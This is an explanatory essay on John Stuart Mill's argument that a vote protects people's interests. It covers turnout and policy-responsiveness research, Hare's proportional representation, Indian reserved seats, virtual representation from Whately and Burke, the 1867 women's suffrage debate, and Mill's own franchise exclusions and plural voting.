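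Mill pointed out that the majority may not rule either. He imagined a country with universal suffrage where candidates win every seat, and Parliament passes its laws, by a narrow majority. If each winner gets 51% of the vote and 51% of members support a law, only about 26% of voters voted for those members.

Groups that seldom vote have less electoral weight than other groups of the same size. In the example of the 100 units, group B got 40 units once its members had the vote. If only half of them voted, while everyone in group A did, a ruler with a good will of 0.1 would give group B about 27 units.

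Low turnout doesn't show that people are content. In the standard account, which Cantoni and colleagues set out, a person votes if

pB + D > C

where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is what she gains if her side wins, D is the satisfaction of voting and C is the trouble it takes. Since p is tiny, even someone with a great deal at stake has little practical reason to vote, and a small obstacle can keep her at home. A whole estate may suffer from foul water while each resident reasons, correctly, that one more vote won't clean it.

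Cantoni and colleagues report that turnout is more unequal when fewer people vote. In California, turnout in local elections is about twice as high when they are held on the same day as national ones, and more of the voters are Hispanic, young or poor. They also cite research linking laws that let young people register early to higher state spending on education. But easier voting does not always help the groups reformers have in mind. Automatic registration raised turnout in Orange County by 5.8 percentage points, mainly among Republicans and independents.

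A group that reliably votes for one party can also be neglected. Suppose a party can build a clinic in one of two districts, each with 1,000 voters. The clinic would raise the party's support from 98% to 99% in the first district and from 50% to 55% in the second. That is 10 extra votes in the first and 50 in the second, so the party builds the clinic in the second, even if people in the first are sicker. The rival party won't offer the first district a clinic either, because hardly anyone there would switch.

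Mill wrote that when a party needs the support of one of its sections to win, that section "possesses a veto on the candidate", and the section that holds out most stubbornly gets its way. He regretted this because he thought people held out more often for their own interests than for the public's. Loyal voters can threaten to stay at home, but if they stay at home often, politicians may ignore them as people who don't vote.

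### Whose wishes American policy follows

Rich and poor Americans have one vote each, so if votes were all that mattered, the government would give their wishes equal weight. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) tested this with 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured some change in federal policy. They estimated support for each change among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded where powerful interest groups stood and whether the government made the change within four years.

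Average citizens' support predicted policy fairly well on its own, but hardly at all once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted about 30% of proposals whether few or many average citizens liked them. It adopted 18% of proposals that one in five affluent people favoured, and 45% of those that four in five favoured.

Average citizens still often got what they wanted, because the affluent usually wanted it too. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence". If they are right, average voters are in much the same position as Mill's workers under a kindly Parliament, treated well for the moment but with little power over their rulers.

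The overlap in opinion also makes the result hard to trust. *When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of them and disagreed on the other 185. The affluent got their way on 98 of these and the middle on 87, a split that could easily be chance. When only the affluent wanted a change, it happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% when only the middle did. The affluent did not always want conservative policies, and they favoured access to the abortion pill RU-486 when the middle opposed it.

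The poor did worse. Of the 70 proposals that a majority of the poor favoured and the other two groups opposed, the government adopted 13, or 18.6%. It adopted 38.5% of those that only the affluent favoured. It even adopted 23.8% of those that all three groups opposed, though with so few cases the difference from the poor's rate may be due to chance.

Bashir (2015) had already questioned using regression on opinions that are so closely correlated. Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that policy ended up about where it would have been if politicians had represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

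Gilens had tried to get round the overlap in his book *Affluence and Influence* (2012), by looking only at proposals on which support differed by more than ten points between income groups. On these, policy followed the affluent and seemed to ignore the poor. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this method can make a group look powerless when it isn't. Some invented figures, with equal numbers of laws in each filled cell, show how:

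| | 30% of the poor in favour | 50% in favour | 70% in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws the rich like more | 30% pass | 40% pass | None |
| Laws the poor like more | None | 20% pass | 30% pass |
| All laws together | 30% pass | 30% pass | 30% pass |

In each of the first two rows, a law is more likely to pass when more of the poor support it, but in the bottom row their support makes no difference. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears in the total. It arises here because laws with more support among the rich pass more often but have less support among the poor.

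Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence. Gilens's method typically gave an influence of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the rich, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 it gives with the real data. When Enns corrected for the paradox in the real data, policy seemed to respond to both groups about equally. But his corrected method also found influence for both groups in artificial data where only one had any. The survey data therefore can't show whether policy followed the wishes of the rich, the poor or both, though they do show that it responded to the public as a whole at least as strongly as to business groups.

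The statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changed the political conclusion, since laws that the rich prefer still pass more often. In their exchange, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?* (2026), Enns doubted that this pattern was an advantage for the rich. In 1986, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor wanted a $700 million cut in Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. By the general pattern, this gap made the cut more likely to pass, which hardly helped the 83% of affluent people who did not favour it.

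Enns is right that the pattern does not show politicians taking orders from the affluent. But the poor have a problem that matters for Mill's argument, whatever its cause. If changes that the poor want more than other people do are harder to enact, perhaps because business or the very rich oppose them, then poor people's votes protect them less well.

Researchers using Gilens's approach have found that policy also follows affluent citizens more closely in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Enns's objection applies to some of this work too. In *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, Elkjær and Klitgaard reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies and found that policy generally reflected the preferences of the rich better, but that results varied widely. WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* lists exceptions, including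 a cross-country comparison in which redistribution matched middle-class preferences best.

In *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, Persson and Sundell (2024) used surveys on about 3,000 policies across a wider group of countries. They tested whether low turnout, economic inequality, weak unions or a lack of rules on campaign money made the bias towards the rich worse. According to PoliticsHome's *The professor will see you now*, none of these made a difference. This is some evidence against turnout as the explanation, but a country's overall turnout is only a rough guide to how many of its poor people vote.

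All of this research is limited to questions that pollsters thought worth asking. This matters for Mill's argument because the busy rulers he describes neglect people largely by never getting round to their problems. Some of those problems, such as the drains in one street, are too local for a national survey.

### Thomas Hare's scheme

Mill's remedy for minorities that always lose was the plan for proportional representation that Thomas Hare published in 1859. Mill ranked it among the greatest improvements anyone had made in government. Lord John Russell had suggested a simpler scheme, in which constituencies would have three members and each elector two votes, so that a minority of a third or more could win one seat. Mill thought this much better than nothing, but it didn't help smaller minorities or those scattered across the country.

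Under Hare's plan, voters can choose any candidate in the country and list others in order of preference. Officials divide the number of voters by the number of seats to get a quota, and any candidate who reaches it wins a seat. Suppose ten towns, each with 100 voters, elect ten members between them. The quota is 100. If each town has ten Catholics who want a Catholic member, they are outvoted in every town under the ordinary system, but under Hare's they can combine their votes to elect one.

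Each ballot paper counts for only one candidate. If the quota is 100 and a candidate is the first choice of 160 voters, she keeps 100 papers and the other 60 pass to the next names on them. Papers for candidates who cannot reach the quota also pass to the next names. Mill was content for officials to choose the surplus papers by lot if they had no better method.

The second choices in Hare's plan help voters whom a party takes for granted. Under the ordinary system, someone who deserts her party for an independent may help its opponents win. Under Hare's plan, she can put the independent first and her party's candidate second, and her vote still counts if the independent loses. The party therefore has to give her a reason to rank it higher. But the plan does nothing for people who don't vote, because they don't add to anyone's quota.

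It also doesn't stop the majority from outvoting the minority inside Parliament, which Mill thought was right. But he expected that the majority would have to answer the minority's members in person and would sometimes find that it was wrong. Mill was thinking especially of the highly educated, whom he expected to gain most, but the same reasoning applies to weavers. A member elected entirely by weavers has a reason to raise their problems and probably knows what those problems are. If no party has a majority, he may also be able to bargain with his vote.

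It is less clear how much proportional representation protects people in practice. Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden use forms of it, and researchers have still found that the affluent have more influence there. Those countries rely mainly on party lists, which give voters less choice between individual candidates than Hare wanted. Even so, the findings suggest that a group can win its fair share of seats and still have too little influence.

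### Seats reserved for a group's own members

India reserves some offices for members of particular groups, although everyone in the area still votes. Reserving an office can change who governs, but the same voters can still vote the officeholder out.

A 1993 amendment to India's constitution reserved a third of the posts of village council head for women, in rotation. In *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), Chattopadhyay and Duflo studied 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Officials there had chosen the reserved councils at random, so the councils led by women should otherwise have been much like the rest.

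Women in both states complained about drinking water more than men did, and councils led by women invested more in it. Roads provide a better test, because women's priorities differed between the states. Councils led by women invested more in roads in West Bengal, where women complained about roads more than men did, and less in Rajasthan, where women complained about them less. If women leaders had simply been better or worse at getting things built, investment in roads would not have followed women's complaints in both states.

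The women who headed councils in reserved posts had no stronger electoral motive than the men. They answered to the same voters, and because the reserved posts rotated, many could expect to lose the reservation at the next election. Better information may have played some part in West Bengal, where women made up about 10% of those at village meetings if the council head was a woman and 7% if not. In Rajasthan, women did not take a larger part in meetings or complain more often to a woman head, yet spending shifted towards water. The women heads probably cared about water already, since fetching it was mostly women's work, and now they could decide what the council dealt with first.

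*Can Mandated Political Representation Increase Policy Influence for Disadvantaged Minorities?* (Pande 2003) studied state legislature seats that only members of disadvantaged castes and tribes could contest. The number of these seats follows each group's share of the population, but officials revise it only after a census, so it lags behind. Pande used the lag to separate the effect of having more legislators from the effect of having more people. More legislators from the disadvantaged castes led to more government jobs set aside for those castes, and more tribal legislators led to more spending on tribal welfare.

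Neither result should occur in Lindbeck and Weibull's model, where parties always carry out their vote-winning promises. Pande concludes that politicians cannot fully commit to such promises, and that their own preferences affect what they do once elected.

Control of the agenda may explain much of this neglect. Even after the residents of the estate with foul water gained the vote, the busy minister in the earlier example might leave the water for another year if few of them turned out or all of them were loyal to one party. A minister who lived on the estate would probably start with the water. Her successor might not, and then the residents would need some way to punish a minister for ignoring it.

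### Whether a vote is enough

A vote does not guarantee that someone's interests are protected, and Mill never thought it did. People without a vote can also be treated well, as American children gained a great deal from their mothers' votes. The evidence best supports a weaker reading of Mill's argument, that a vote helps, and helps much more when voters turn out, might switch sides, and have someone in office who will raise their problems.

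Mill's own claim was about security, and the vote is harder to replace as a source of security. A neglected group that has the vote can organise, turn out or change parties without anyone's permission, while a group without it must first persuade someone else to act. The vote is necessary for security only if nothing else can give rulers as lasting a reason to attend to a group's interests.

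## The claim that others can guard the interests of people without votes

Rulers might have a reason to protect people without votes if they share their interests. If a law that ruins the weavers also ruins the men who pass it, the weavers are fairly safe without a vote, however little those men care about them. Virtual representation rests on this idea. It is the claim that legislators elected by others can represent people without votes because their interests coincide. Such a legislator is a guardian, someone charged with looking after people who did not choose him and cannot remove him.

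### Whately and the American colonists

In 1765 Parliament put a stamp duty on newspapers, legal papers and other documents in the American colonies, which elected none of its members. The colonists objected that only their own representatives could tax them. Thomas Whately, an MP and Treasury official who had helped to draft the tax, replied in a pamphlet, excerpted in Teaching American History's *The Regulations Lately Made*. He agreed that nobody should pay a tax their representatives had not consented to, but thought the colonists had representatives in Parliament.

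Whately pointed out that nine-tenths of the people of Britain did not vote either, and that many of them were far from poor. They included women with large estates, holders of government debt, rich London merchants, and the people of Leeds, Halifax, Birmingham and Manchester, each of which was larger than any town in the colonies. Yet nobody, he argued, thought that Parliament taxed these people without their consent. In his view, every member sat for the whole nation and had a duty to put the general interest above that of the place that chose him. He concluded that, of British subjects, "none are actually, all are virtually represented in Parliament".

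Whately's proof was Old Sarum, an almost deserted site that sent two members to the Commons. If members represented only their own electors, he argued, Old Sarum would have liberties that Birmingham lacked, which he thought absurd. Reformers thought Old Sarum did have such liberties. James Otis of Massachusetts answered that if Manchester and Birmingham had no members, they ought to have some.

Whately also warned the colonists that if they were outside Parliament's authority and it did not represent them, they could expect it to treat their interests only as subservient to Britain's. Mill made a similar argument a century later, but against the kind of representation Whately was defending. Whately's case therefore depends on whether a duty to the whole nation counts as representation when nothing enforces it.

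The Maryland lawyer Daniel Dulany, in *Considerations* (a 1765 pamphlet unconnected with Mill's book), called the virtual representation of the colonies "a mere cobweb". He did not deny that virtual representation worked in Britain, where, he argued, many voters owned each kind of property. A leaseholder without a vote was safe because Parliament could not tax leaseholds without also taxing voters and its own members. But a tax on America could cost English voters nothing. It might even be popular in England, because money raised in Boston reduced the amount Parliament had to raise at home.

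Whately's own pamphlet suggests that Dulany was right to worry. Whately wrote that it would be difficult to persuade the British, whose poorest cottagers paid heavy duties, that the colonists could not afford to contribute more. He also stressed that the money would go towards the colonies' defence. That is a reply to the charge of plunder but not to Dulany's point, since British taxpayers would otherwise have had to pay for that defence.

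The colonists then made the British share the cost by no longer buying their goods. Merchants and manufacturers who had lost orders petitioned Parliament, which repealed the tax in 1766. But Parliament also declared that it could make laws for the colonies in all cases whatsoever, and the next year it taxed them again.

### Burke on the Catholics of Ireland

Edmund Burke, the Irish-born MP and political writer, gave the most careful account of virtual representation while arguing that Irish Catholics did not have it. Catholics had been unable to vote since 1728, though by his count Ireland had about two million of them and six or seven hundred thousand Protestants. Sir Hercules Langrishe, who sat in the Irish Parliament for a borough that he practically owned, thought Catholics should enjoy everything "under the state" without being "the state itself". In *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe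 on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792), Burke replied that Catholics were asking for a part in the state and that nobody had proposed to make them the whole of it.

Later in the letter, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, Burke says that virtual representation exists where there is "a communion of interests and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between people and those who act in their name. He thought this was often better than election, because voters can choose badly, while people who share an interest seldom mistake it. But he said it could not last long without "a substratum in the actual", meaning that the member must have some real relation to the people concerned.

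Hanna Pitkin explains in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that Burke thought of a nation as having a few large and lasting interests, such as trade and farming, which belong to no one in particular. On this view, Birmingham did not need its own member of Parliament if Bristol, which also depended on trade, elected one. When Bristol's member defended trade, he defended Birmingham's trade too, and Bristol's voters gave him a reason to keep doing it. By the same reasoning, an interest that no voters share has nobody to defend it.

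Irish Catholics were in this position. No member depended on a Catholic vote, so none had to care what the anti-Catholic laws did to Catholics. Burke thought they were worse off than people whom Parliament had merely overlooked, because the law had given power over them to "an adverse description", a group defined by not being Catholic.

Burke writes that when poor people rioted over local grievances between 1761 and 1766, the authorities treated the riots as a conspiracy against the state and tried to implicate respectable Catholics. He thought this happened because candidates for Parliament "neither loved, nor respected, nor feared" Catholics. He also reports that after a law of 1768 required a general election every eight years, some landlords refused to let land to Catholics, since a Protestant tenant could bring them a vote and a Catholic could not. Burke was an advocate for the Catholics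 and admitted that he could not easily document such things, but the landlords' motive is plausible.

Burke expected the vote to help partly by bringing Protestants and Catholics into contact. Thousands of Protestants in Ireland, he wrote, had never talked to a Catholic except to a servant or a gardener's workman, or to ask the way. A candidate who had to keep asking Catholics for favours would at least get to know some. Burke wanted only Catholics with property to vote, and thought their votes would hardly change the result of any election. If so, few members would have had much reason to fear them, and his case rests more on knowledge and respect than on the threat of removal. The Irish Parliament gave Catholics the vote in 1793, though they could not sit in Parliament until 1829.

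Pitkin also shows a weakness in Burke's view. If interests exist apart from the people who have them, a member can claim to know Birmingham's interest without asking anyone there. Burke trusted ordinary people to feel that something was wrong, but not to identify the cause or the remedy. A member who took this view could sincerely conclude that weavers who complained about their wages had misunderstood their own problem.

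### James Mill and William Thompson on women

James Mill rejected virtual representation when Whigs used it to defend a narrow franchise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it would lead to misgovernment by the few. Yet he used much the same idea. In his essay on government, quoted in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*, he says that people whose interests are "indisputably included in those of other individuals" can be denied the vote "without inconvenience". He meant children, whose interests were included in their parents', and women, almost all of whom had a father or husband whose interests included theirs. He also suggested that even men under forty might do without the vote, because most older men have sons and care what happens to them.

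This claim has some merit. A tax on grain makes bread more expensive for the whole household, so a husband's vote on it might have served his wife about as well as her own. But James Mill's argument required their interests to coincide on every matter that Parliament might decide, including what the law allowed a husband to do to his wife.

William Thompson, a landowner and socialist from County Cork, answered James Mill in *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825), and credited many of its ideas to his friend Anna Wheeler. Thompson turned Mill's argument about unchecked rulers against him, because the law gave every husband unchecked power over his wife. Thompson argued that if people abuse unchecked power, as Mill claimed, husbands would abuse theirs as kings did, and wives needed protection. If husbands were an exception, kings might be too, and Mill could no longer prove that a people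 needs representatives.

Thompson then argued that women's interests were not safely included in those of a father or husband. Some women had neither. Adult daughters had fathers, but so did adult sons, and nobody thought that a grown man needed no legal rights because his father would protect his interests. Thompson thought that a wife's interests were "included" in her husband's only because the law let him override them. He added that even if two people had the same interests, this would be no reason to take away the rights of either, and that if it did not matter which of them voted, it could as well be the wife.

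This reply is strong against James Mill, but it relies on his premise. Anyone who thinks, as Macaulay did, that the premise is false can accept that James Mill contradicted himself and still believe that most husbands are good guardians of their wives' interests. Macaulay himself did not draw that conclusion. In his 1829 attack, he complained that James Mill had dismissed the interests of half the human race without offering any facts, and asked whether a Turk had the same interests as the women of his harem.

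John Stuart Mill sided with the critics. He wrote in his *Autobiography* that women's interests are included in men's exactly as much as subjects' interests are included in those of kings. In chapter 8 of *Considerations*, he says that sex is as irrelevant to political rights as height or hair colour. He adds that if there is any difference, women need the vote more, because they are physically weaker and so depend more on the law for protection. This argument requires only that some husbands will be tyrants and that their wives will need the law's help.

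### The Commons debate of May 1867

Mill challenged the claim that women's interests were safe with their fathers, husbands and brothers when he introduced his women's suffrage amendment in the Commons on 20 May 1867 (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 May 1867 vol 187 cc779-852*). He observed that this was "exactly what is said of all unrepresented classes". With irony, he argued that employers virtually represented their workmen, since both wanted a high price for calico and lower taxes, and all employers were kind. MPs who were about to give votes to working men could hardly accept this reasoning, and Mill asked why they accepted it about women.

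Mill then gave examples of how women's guardians had treated them. Christ's Hospital, a charity school founded for both sexes, was educating 1,100 boys and 26 girls. Elizabeth Garrett had found one legal way into the medical profession, through the Society of Apothecaries, which then closed it to other women. Mill asked for an official report on how many women their "male protectors" beat, kicked or trampled to death each year. He wanted it to list the killers' sentences, along with the value of the property whose theft the same judges had punished equally.

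Mill's best example was the property of married women. By common law, a husband could take his wife's savings and earnings and spend them as he liked. Rich families avoided this with marriage settlements, which put a daughter's property in trust. Mill asked why MPs did not give the daughters of the poor the same justice they secured for their own. MPs paid lawyers to solve the problem for their own families, so ignorance cannot explain why they had left the law alone.

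Edward Karslake, who led the reply, described the husband's powers with some relish. A husband could lock up a wife who "gadded about", and some lawyers held that he could beat her, though Karslake advised against it. He thought that improving men would do more than votes to prevent brutality, and said that not one lady in Essex had asked him to support the motion. Samuel Laing accepted that Parliament might need to revise the property law where it was harsh, but he opposed giving women the vote, appealing to instinct and to Shakespeare's heroines Ophelia and Desdemona, whom he could not imagine at an election.

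Laing's concession contains the most serious objection to Mill, which is that Parliament can change an unjust law without giving women the vote. Mill answered that Parliament had known about the injustice for years and had done nothing. He also remarked drily that women lacked one "practical argument", because they did not hold great meetings in the parks.

Some people thought that women's indirect influence was enough. Mill replied that the rich also had a great deal of indirect influence, and nobody proposed to take away their votes because of it. He agreed that women had power, but wanted those who used it to do so openly and take responsibility for it.

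The amendment lost by 196 votes to 73, according to Hansard. History of Parliament gives 75 for Mill's side, which includes Mill and the Conservative Russell Gurney, who were tellers (they counted the votes) and so are not in Hansard's 73. Including both sides' tellers, the result was 198 to 75.

Mill's motion would have given the vote only to women who met the property qualification, nearly all of whom were unmarried or widowed. It would not have given wives the vote, although his worst examples concerned them. He hoped that these few voters would let "the general feelings of women" reach the House. Burke had required virtual representation to have a basis in actual representation, and Mill was in effect offering wives representation of this kind. The basis was imperfect, since a widow was no longer under a husband's control, but a single woman who might marry had good reason to care how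 the law treated wives.

### When a guardian is reliable

These disputes suggest three conditions for relying on a guardian. Neglect must also harm the guardian. The guardian must not gain more than it loses from neglect on the particular issue. And someone must be able to penalise the guardian, even if the people in its care cannot.

In the earlier example of the busy minister, a problem moves up the list if voters share the harm. Foul water on an estate without votes scored only 200, so the minister left it alone. Suppose the same water also reached some voters' houses and did them 600 points of harm. With good will still at 0.1, that would add 660, bringing the water to 860, ahead of the buses at 550. The minister would deal with it first without caring any more about the estate. But if those voters bought filters, the score would fall back to 200, and the estate would have to wait. Marriage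 settlements worked like the filters, because they gave MPs a private way to protect daughters whom the law could have ruined.

Suffering the same harm as people without votes is not enough to make a guardian protect them if the guardian gains more than it loses. A mill owner who lives downstream of his own mill drinks the same water as his weavers, but he may save more by dumping dye in the river than he would pay to have clean water brought to his house.

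Penalties can come from a third party. The trustees of a marriage settlement controlled money meant for someone else, but a judge in the Court of Chancery could make them repay what they misused. A husband at common law had no such judge over him. Some guardians do well out of love or conscience, without the threat of a penalty, but it is difficult to know beforehand which ones will. Many husbands no doubt never touched their wives' wages.

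All three conditions concern motives. A guardian who meets them may still misunderstand what people need. Burke's Protestants, for example, might have misunderstood what Catholics needed after a lifetime of talking to them only as masters to servants.

Whately's example of Birmingham is a good test of the claim because the town had no MP of its own until 1832. Its manufacturers' trade interests were quite well protected, because members for Bristol and London had constituents who lost money when Birmingham did and had little to gain from its ruin. Some Birmingham men also owned freeholds that gave them votes in Warwickshire county elections, and in 1774 they helped elect Sir Charles Holte against the wishes of much of the county's gentry. After that, a county member took a risk if he ignored the town.

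Birmingham's workers shared this protection when foreign sales of buckles were at stake, but the people who had defended them against foreign competition opposed them over wages. Adam Smith noted in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that Parliament had passed many laws against workers who combined to raise wages and none against masters who combined to lower them. In 1799 and 1800 it passed general laws against workers' combinations. Burke's way of thinking suggests that Birmingham had a single interest, "trade", which hides this conflict. A guardian's reliability therefore has to be judged separately on each matter.

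On wives' earnings, MPs met none of the three conditions. They lost no earnings under the law, they gained from it as husbands, and no wife could vote against them. The conditions therefore imply that MPs would neglect wives' interests, and for a long time they did. But in 1870 Parliament let wives keep what they earned, and in 1882 it gave them control of all their property, decades before any woman could vote in a parliamentary election.

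Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, explain the reforms through men's self-interest. In their economic model, a man gains from power over his own wife but loses when other men have the same power over his daughters. He also wants his grandchildren to be well educated, and mothers with more power get their children more education. As education becomes more valuable, men come to prefer a law that gives rights to all wives, including their own. If this is right, the reforms came once neglecting women's interests harmed men enough.

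The extension of the vote to working men in 1867 may also have helped, because few of them could afford a settlement for a daughter. But their wives often worked for wages, so as husbands they also had something to lose. Whichever explanation is right, the reforms count against any claim that people without votes can never get justice from those who have them. They fit Mill's claim about security better, since wives had to wait until men's interests or consciences changed.

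### Members whom other people elect

Parvu (2010) explains in *The Avatars of virtual representation* that modern theorists no longer assume fixed national interests or a natural aristocracy able to discern them, but still accept the part of virtual representation that holds that a member can represent people who did not elect him. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls this surrogate representation. Her example is Barney Frank, a gay congressman elected in Massachusetts, who felt responsible for gay and lesbian Americans throughout the country and heard from many of them.

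Mansbridge was thinking mainly of voters whose side loses in their own district, but surrogates can also speak for people with no vote. They may know these people's problems at first hand, as the Indian women who headed village councils did, and they can raise them without waiting for a majority of their own voters to care. Mansbridge suggests judging the legislature as a whole, by whether every important point of view has someone to express it in deliberation and whether each conflicting interest has weight roughly in proportion to the number of people who share it.

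A legislature could meet this standard for people without votes, but those people could not make it do so again. Mansbridge notes that surrogate representatives do not answer to the people they speak for outside their districts, except where those people give money to their campaigns. A rich supporter in another state can stop donating, but a poor one has no donations to withhold.

Mill was a surrogate for women, but it was the men of Westminster who had elected him. When they replaced him in 1868, the women who had signed his petition could do nothing to keep him in Parliament. His allies still achieved a good deal. Gurney took the married women's property bill of 1870 through the Commons, though the Lords cut it back severely. Jacob Bright, the Liberal MP for Manchester, won women the right to vote in municipal elections in 1869.

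In May 1870 the Commons approved Jacob Bright's women's suffrage bill in principle by 124 votes to 91. Eight days later, after Gladstone's government had come out against it, members rejected it by 220 to 94. Bright's older brother John, one of the most famous reformers in Britain, had voted with Mill for women's suffrage in 1867, but History of Parliament records that he voted against it in 1876. He may have had honest reasons, but he did not need women's votes, so he did not have to explain those reasons to them.

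## The people Mill himself would have denied a vote

Mill wanted women to vote on the same terms as men, but the terms he set in chapter 8 of *Considerations* would have excluded many people of both sexes. He would have refused a vote to anyone who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, who paid no direct tax, who had taken parish relief within about the last five years, or who was bankrupt. He admitted these exclusions were evils, but thought they had to last as long as the conditions that made them necessary.

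### Schooling, taxes and debts

Mill's education test would have required each applicant for the vote to copy a sentence from an English book in front of a registrar and do a sum in proportion, such as working out the price of twelve loaves from the price of three. He argued that a vote is power over the whole community, and that people without these skills cannot pursue even their own interests intelligently. He thought justice required schooling that the poorest could afford. But if the state had failed to provide it, people who could not read would still have to wait for the vote, because "universal teaching must precede universal enfranchisement".

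This leaves people whom Parliament has already neglected dependent on it to build their schools. Evidence from Brazil also counts against Mill's premise. When voting machines let people with little schooling cast valid votes, health spending rose and uneducated mothers got more prenatal care. These voters may have known little about policy in general, but their votes seem to have served their interests.

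Mill worried that officials would abuse a harder test. He would rather have withheld the vote from everyone than let a public officer choose who got it, and he trusted fixed rules and publicity to keep a simple test fair. Later literacy tests in the American South, where people with doctorates complained about registration, suggest that he trusted these safeguards too much.

The tax rule is the protective argument applied to taxpayers. Mill says that people who pay no taxes can vote to spend other people's money and "have every motive to be lavish". Labouring families did pay duties on tea and sugar, but he thought they hardly noticed. He therefore suggested a small direct tax on every adult, perhaps one that rose and fell with public spending, so that everyone could qualify to vote and would feel the cost of what they voted for.

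A small tax would not have changed people's motives much. In the earlier example of five earners, the person on £30 a week paid the tax and still voted for it, because he got back more than he paid. A labourer whose yearly tax rose by a penny to fund a hospital would have almost as much reason to vote for it as a neighbour who paid nothing.

Mill would have denied bankrupts the vote until they had paid their debts, or at least shown that they had gone a long time without relying on charity. He would also have suspended the vote of anyone who had left their taxes unpaid for too long for it to be an oversight.

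### Life on parish relief

In England and Wales, each parish taxed local property to support people who could not support themselves. Under the Poor Law of 1834, which Mill backed, most parishes belonged to unions run by boards of guardians. The guardians could offer an applicant a small allowance of money, bread or medicine at home, or a place in a workhouse, which separated husbands from wives and parents from children. Many recipients were children, widows, or people too old or sick to work.

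Local ratepayers and property owners elected the guardians, and those with more valuable property had more votes. A widow on relief therefore could not vote for either the Parliament that wrote the poor laws or the guardians who decided whether she could stay in her own home.

Mill wanted to keep denying the vote to people who received poor relief. In his view, someone who cannot earn his own living should not be "helping himself to the money of others" through his vote. He thought that a person who depends on the community for survival gives up his claim to equal rights, and that the people who support him may manage common affairs without him. The borough rule in force in 1861 took away a man's vote for one year after he received relief, but Mill proposed five years.

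If the danger of neglect is a reason to give someone a vote, as the protective argument holds, people on relief seem to have had as strong a claim as anyone in Victorian Britain. Neglect by Parliament might cost a mill owner some profit, but people on relief depended on its laws for food and shelter. Voters also gained from treating them badly, since every shilling the guardians saved on bread reduced the local tax.

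### Escape, and power over others

Mill replied that nobody had to remain excluded, because everyone could meet his conditions if they chose, or ought to be able to. Turner (2024) points out in *What justifies electoral voice?* that in treating people on relief this way, Mill assumed they were responsible for their own poverty.

That assumption soon proved weak. The American Civil War, which began in the month *Considerations* appeared, cut off the supply of cotton to the Lancashire mills. By the end of 1862, hundreds of thousands of people in the cotton districts were living on relief or charity. Under Mill's rule, a spinner who lost his job through no fault of his own and last drew relief that December could not have voted until December 1867, however quickly he went back to work.

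Mill added that anyone who could not escape this exclusion would be so wretched that they would not feel the loss of a vote. But a vote can protect people whether or not they miss it. Mill's reply is also hard to reconcile with his view that being ruled without a say degrades people even if they do not notice.

A better defence, which Mill did not make, is that people moved on and off relief. If nearly every adult had the vote, many voters would have been poor once or would fear becoming poor in old age. They would have a reason to protect people on relief, because harsh guardians might one day harm the voters themselves. This defence is weaker for people with lifelong disabilities, since few voters expect to be in their position. It would hardly have worked in 1861, when few voters had much reason to fear the workhouse.

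Mill's other reply is that a vote is power over other people. In chapter 10 he says nobody has a moral right to such power, and compares a voter to a juror, who must decide on the evidence rather than his own wishes. He accepts that people need votes partly for their own protection, but says they have an equal duty to use them to protect everyone else.

A pauper's vote on the poor laws would have affected what the neighbours paid, as Mill said, but a landowner's vote on the corn laws had affected what his neighbours paid for bread, and Mill did not propose to disqualify landowners. People on relief were also far too few to take anybody's money by themselves. They made up roughly one in twenty of the population on any given day, and many were children. They would have had to persuade other voters, which is the position Mill wanted every class to be in. His own principles therefore give him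 little reason to exclude them. Parliament ended the disqualification in 1918.

### Mill's view of the poor

Arlen (2023), in *Liberal Plebeianism*, disputes Lederman's argument that Mill regarded the working class as fundamentally "barbaric". Mill did sometimes write this way. In an 1839 essay he asked whether even the more educated workers feared "the barbarians whom Universal Suffrage would let in".

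Arlen presents Mill as a lifelong opponent of oligarchy, or rule by a rich few. Mill wrote in 1837 that reformers must be "tribunes of the poor", after the Roman officials who defended common people. He attacked the army for giving careers to the sons of the rich at public expense, and complained when a Devon magistrate got only a minor penalty for brutally assaulting his maidservant. In the same 1839 essay where he mentions barbarians, he wanted some "respectable" workers to have the vote as a counterweight to the new middle-class electors. He also supported moderate Chartist leaders who stood for Parliament, so that Parliament could hear workers' opinions first-hand.

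Both readings have good evidence, partly because they concern different people. Mill admired workers who read newspapers and joined political associations, and feared those who did neither. Arlen accepts that the exclusions show the limits of Mill's trust. Lederman's reading fits the rule on parish relief better, since that rule would have denied a vote even to a well-read artisan who took relief during a bad winter.

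### Extra votes for the educated

Even with these exclusions, Mill expected manual workers to make up most of the electorate. He feared they would judge badly and pass class legislation, which benefits the dominant class for the moment but does lasting harm to the whole community. His examples include restrictions on machinery and a ban on paying skilled workers more than unskilled ones. He did not think workers were unusually selfish, but kings and aristocrats had nearly always pursued interests that conflicted with the general good, and he saw no reason to expect better of workers.

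Mill's remedy was plural voting, which gives some people more than one vote. In *Thoughts on Parliamentary Reform* (1859), he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a lawyer or doctor. In *Considerations* he left the numbers open. Foremen, merchants and employers would qualify for extra votes after doing their jobs successfully for about three years. Graduates and members of the professions would also qualify, and the poorest labourer could do so by passing an examination. Mill refused to give extra votes for wealth because he thought getting rich depended much more on luck than on merit.

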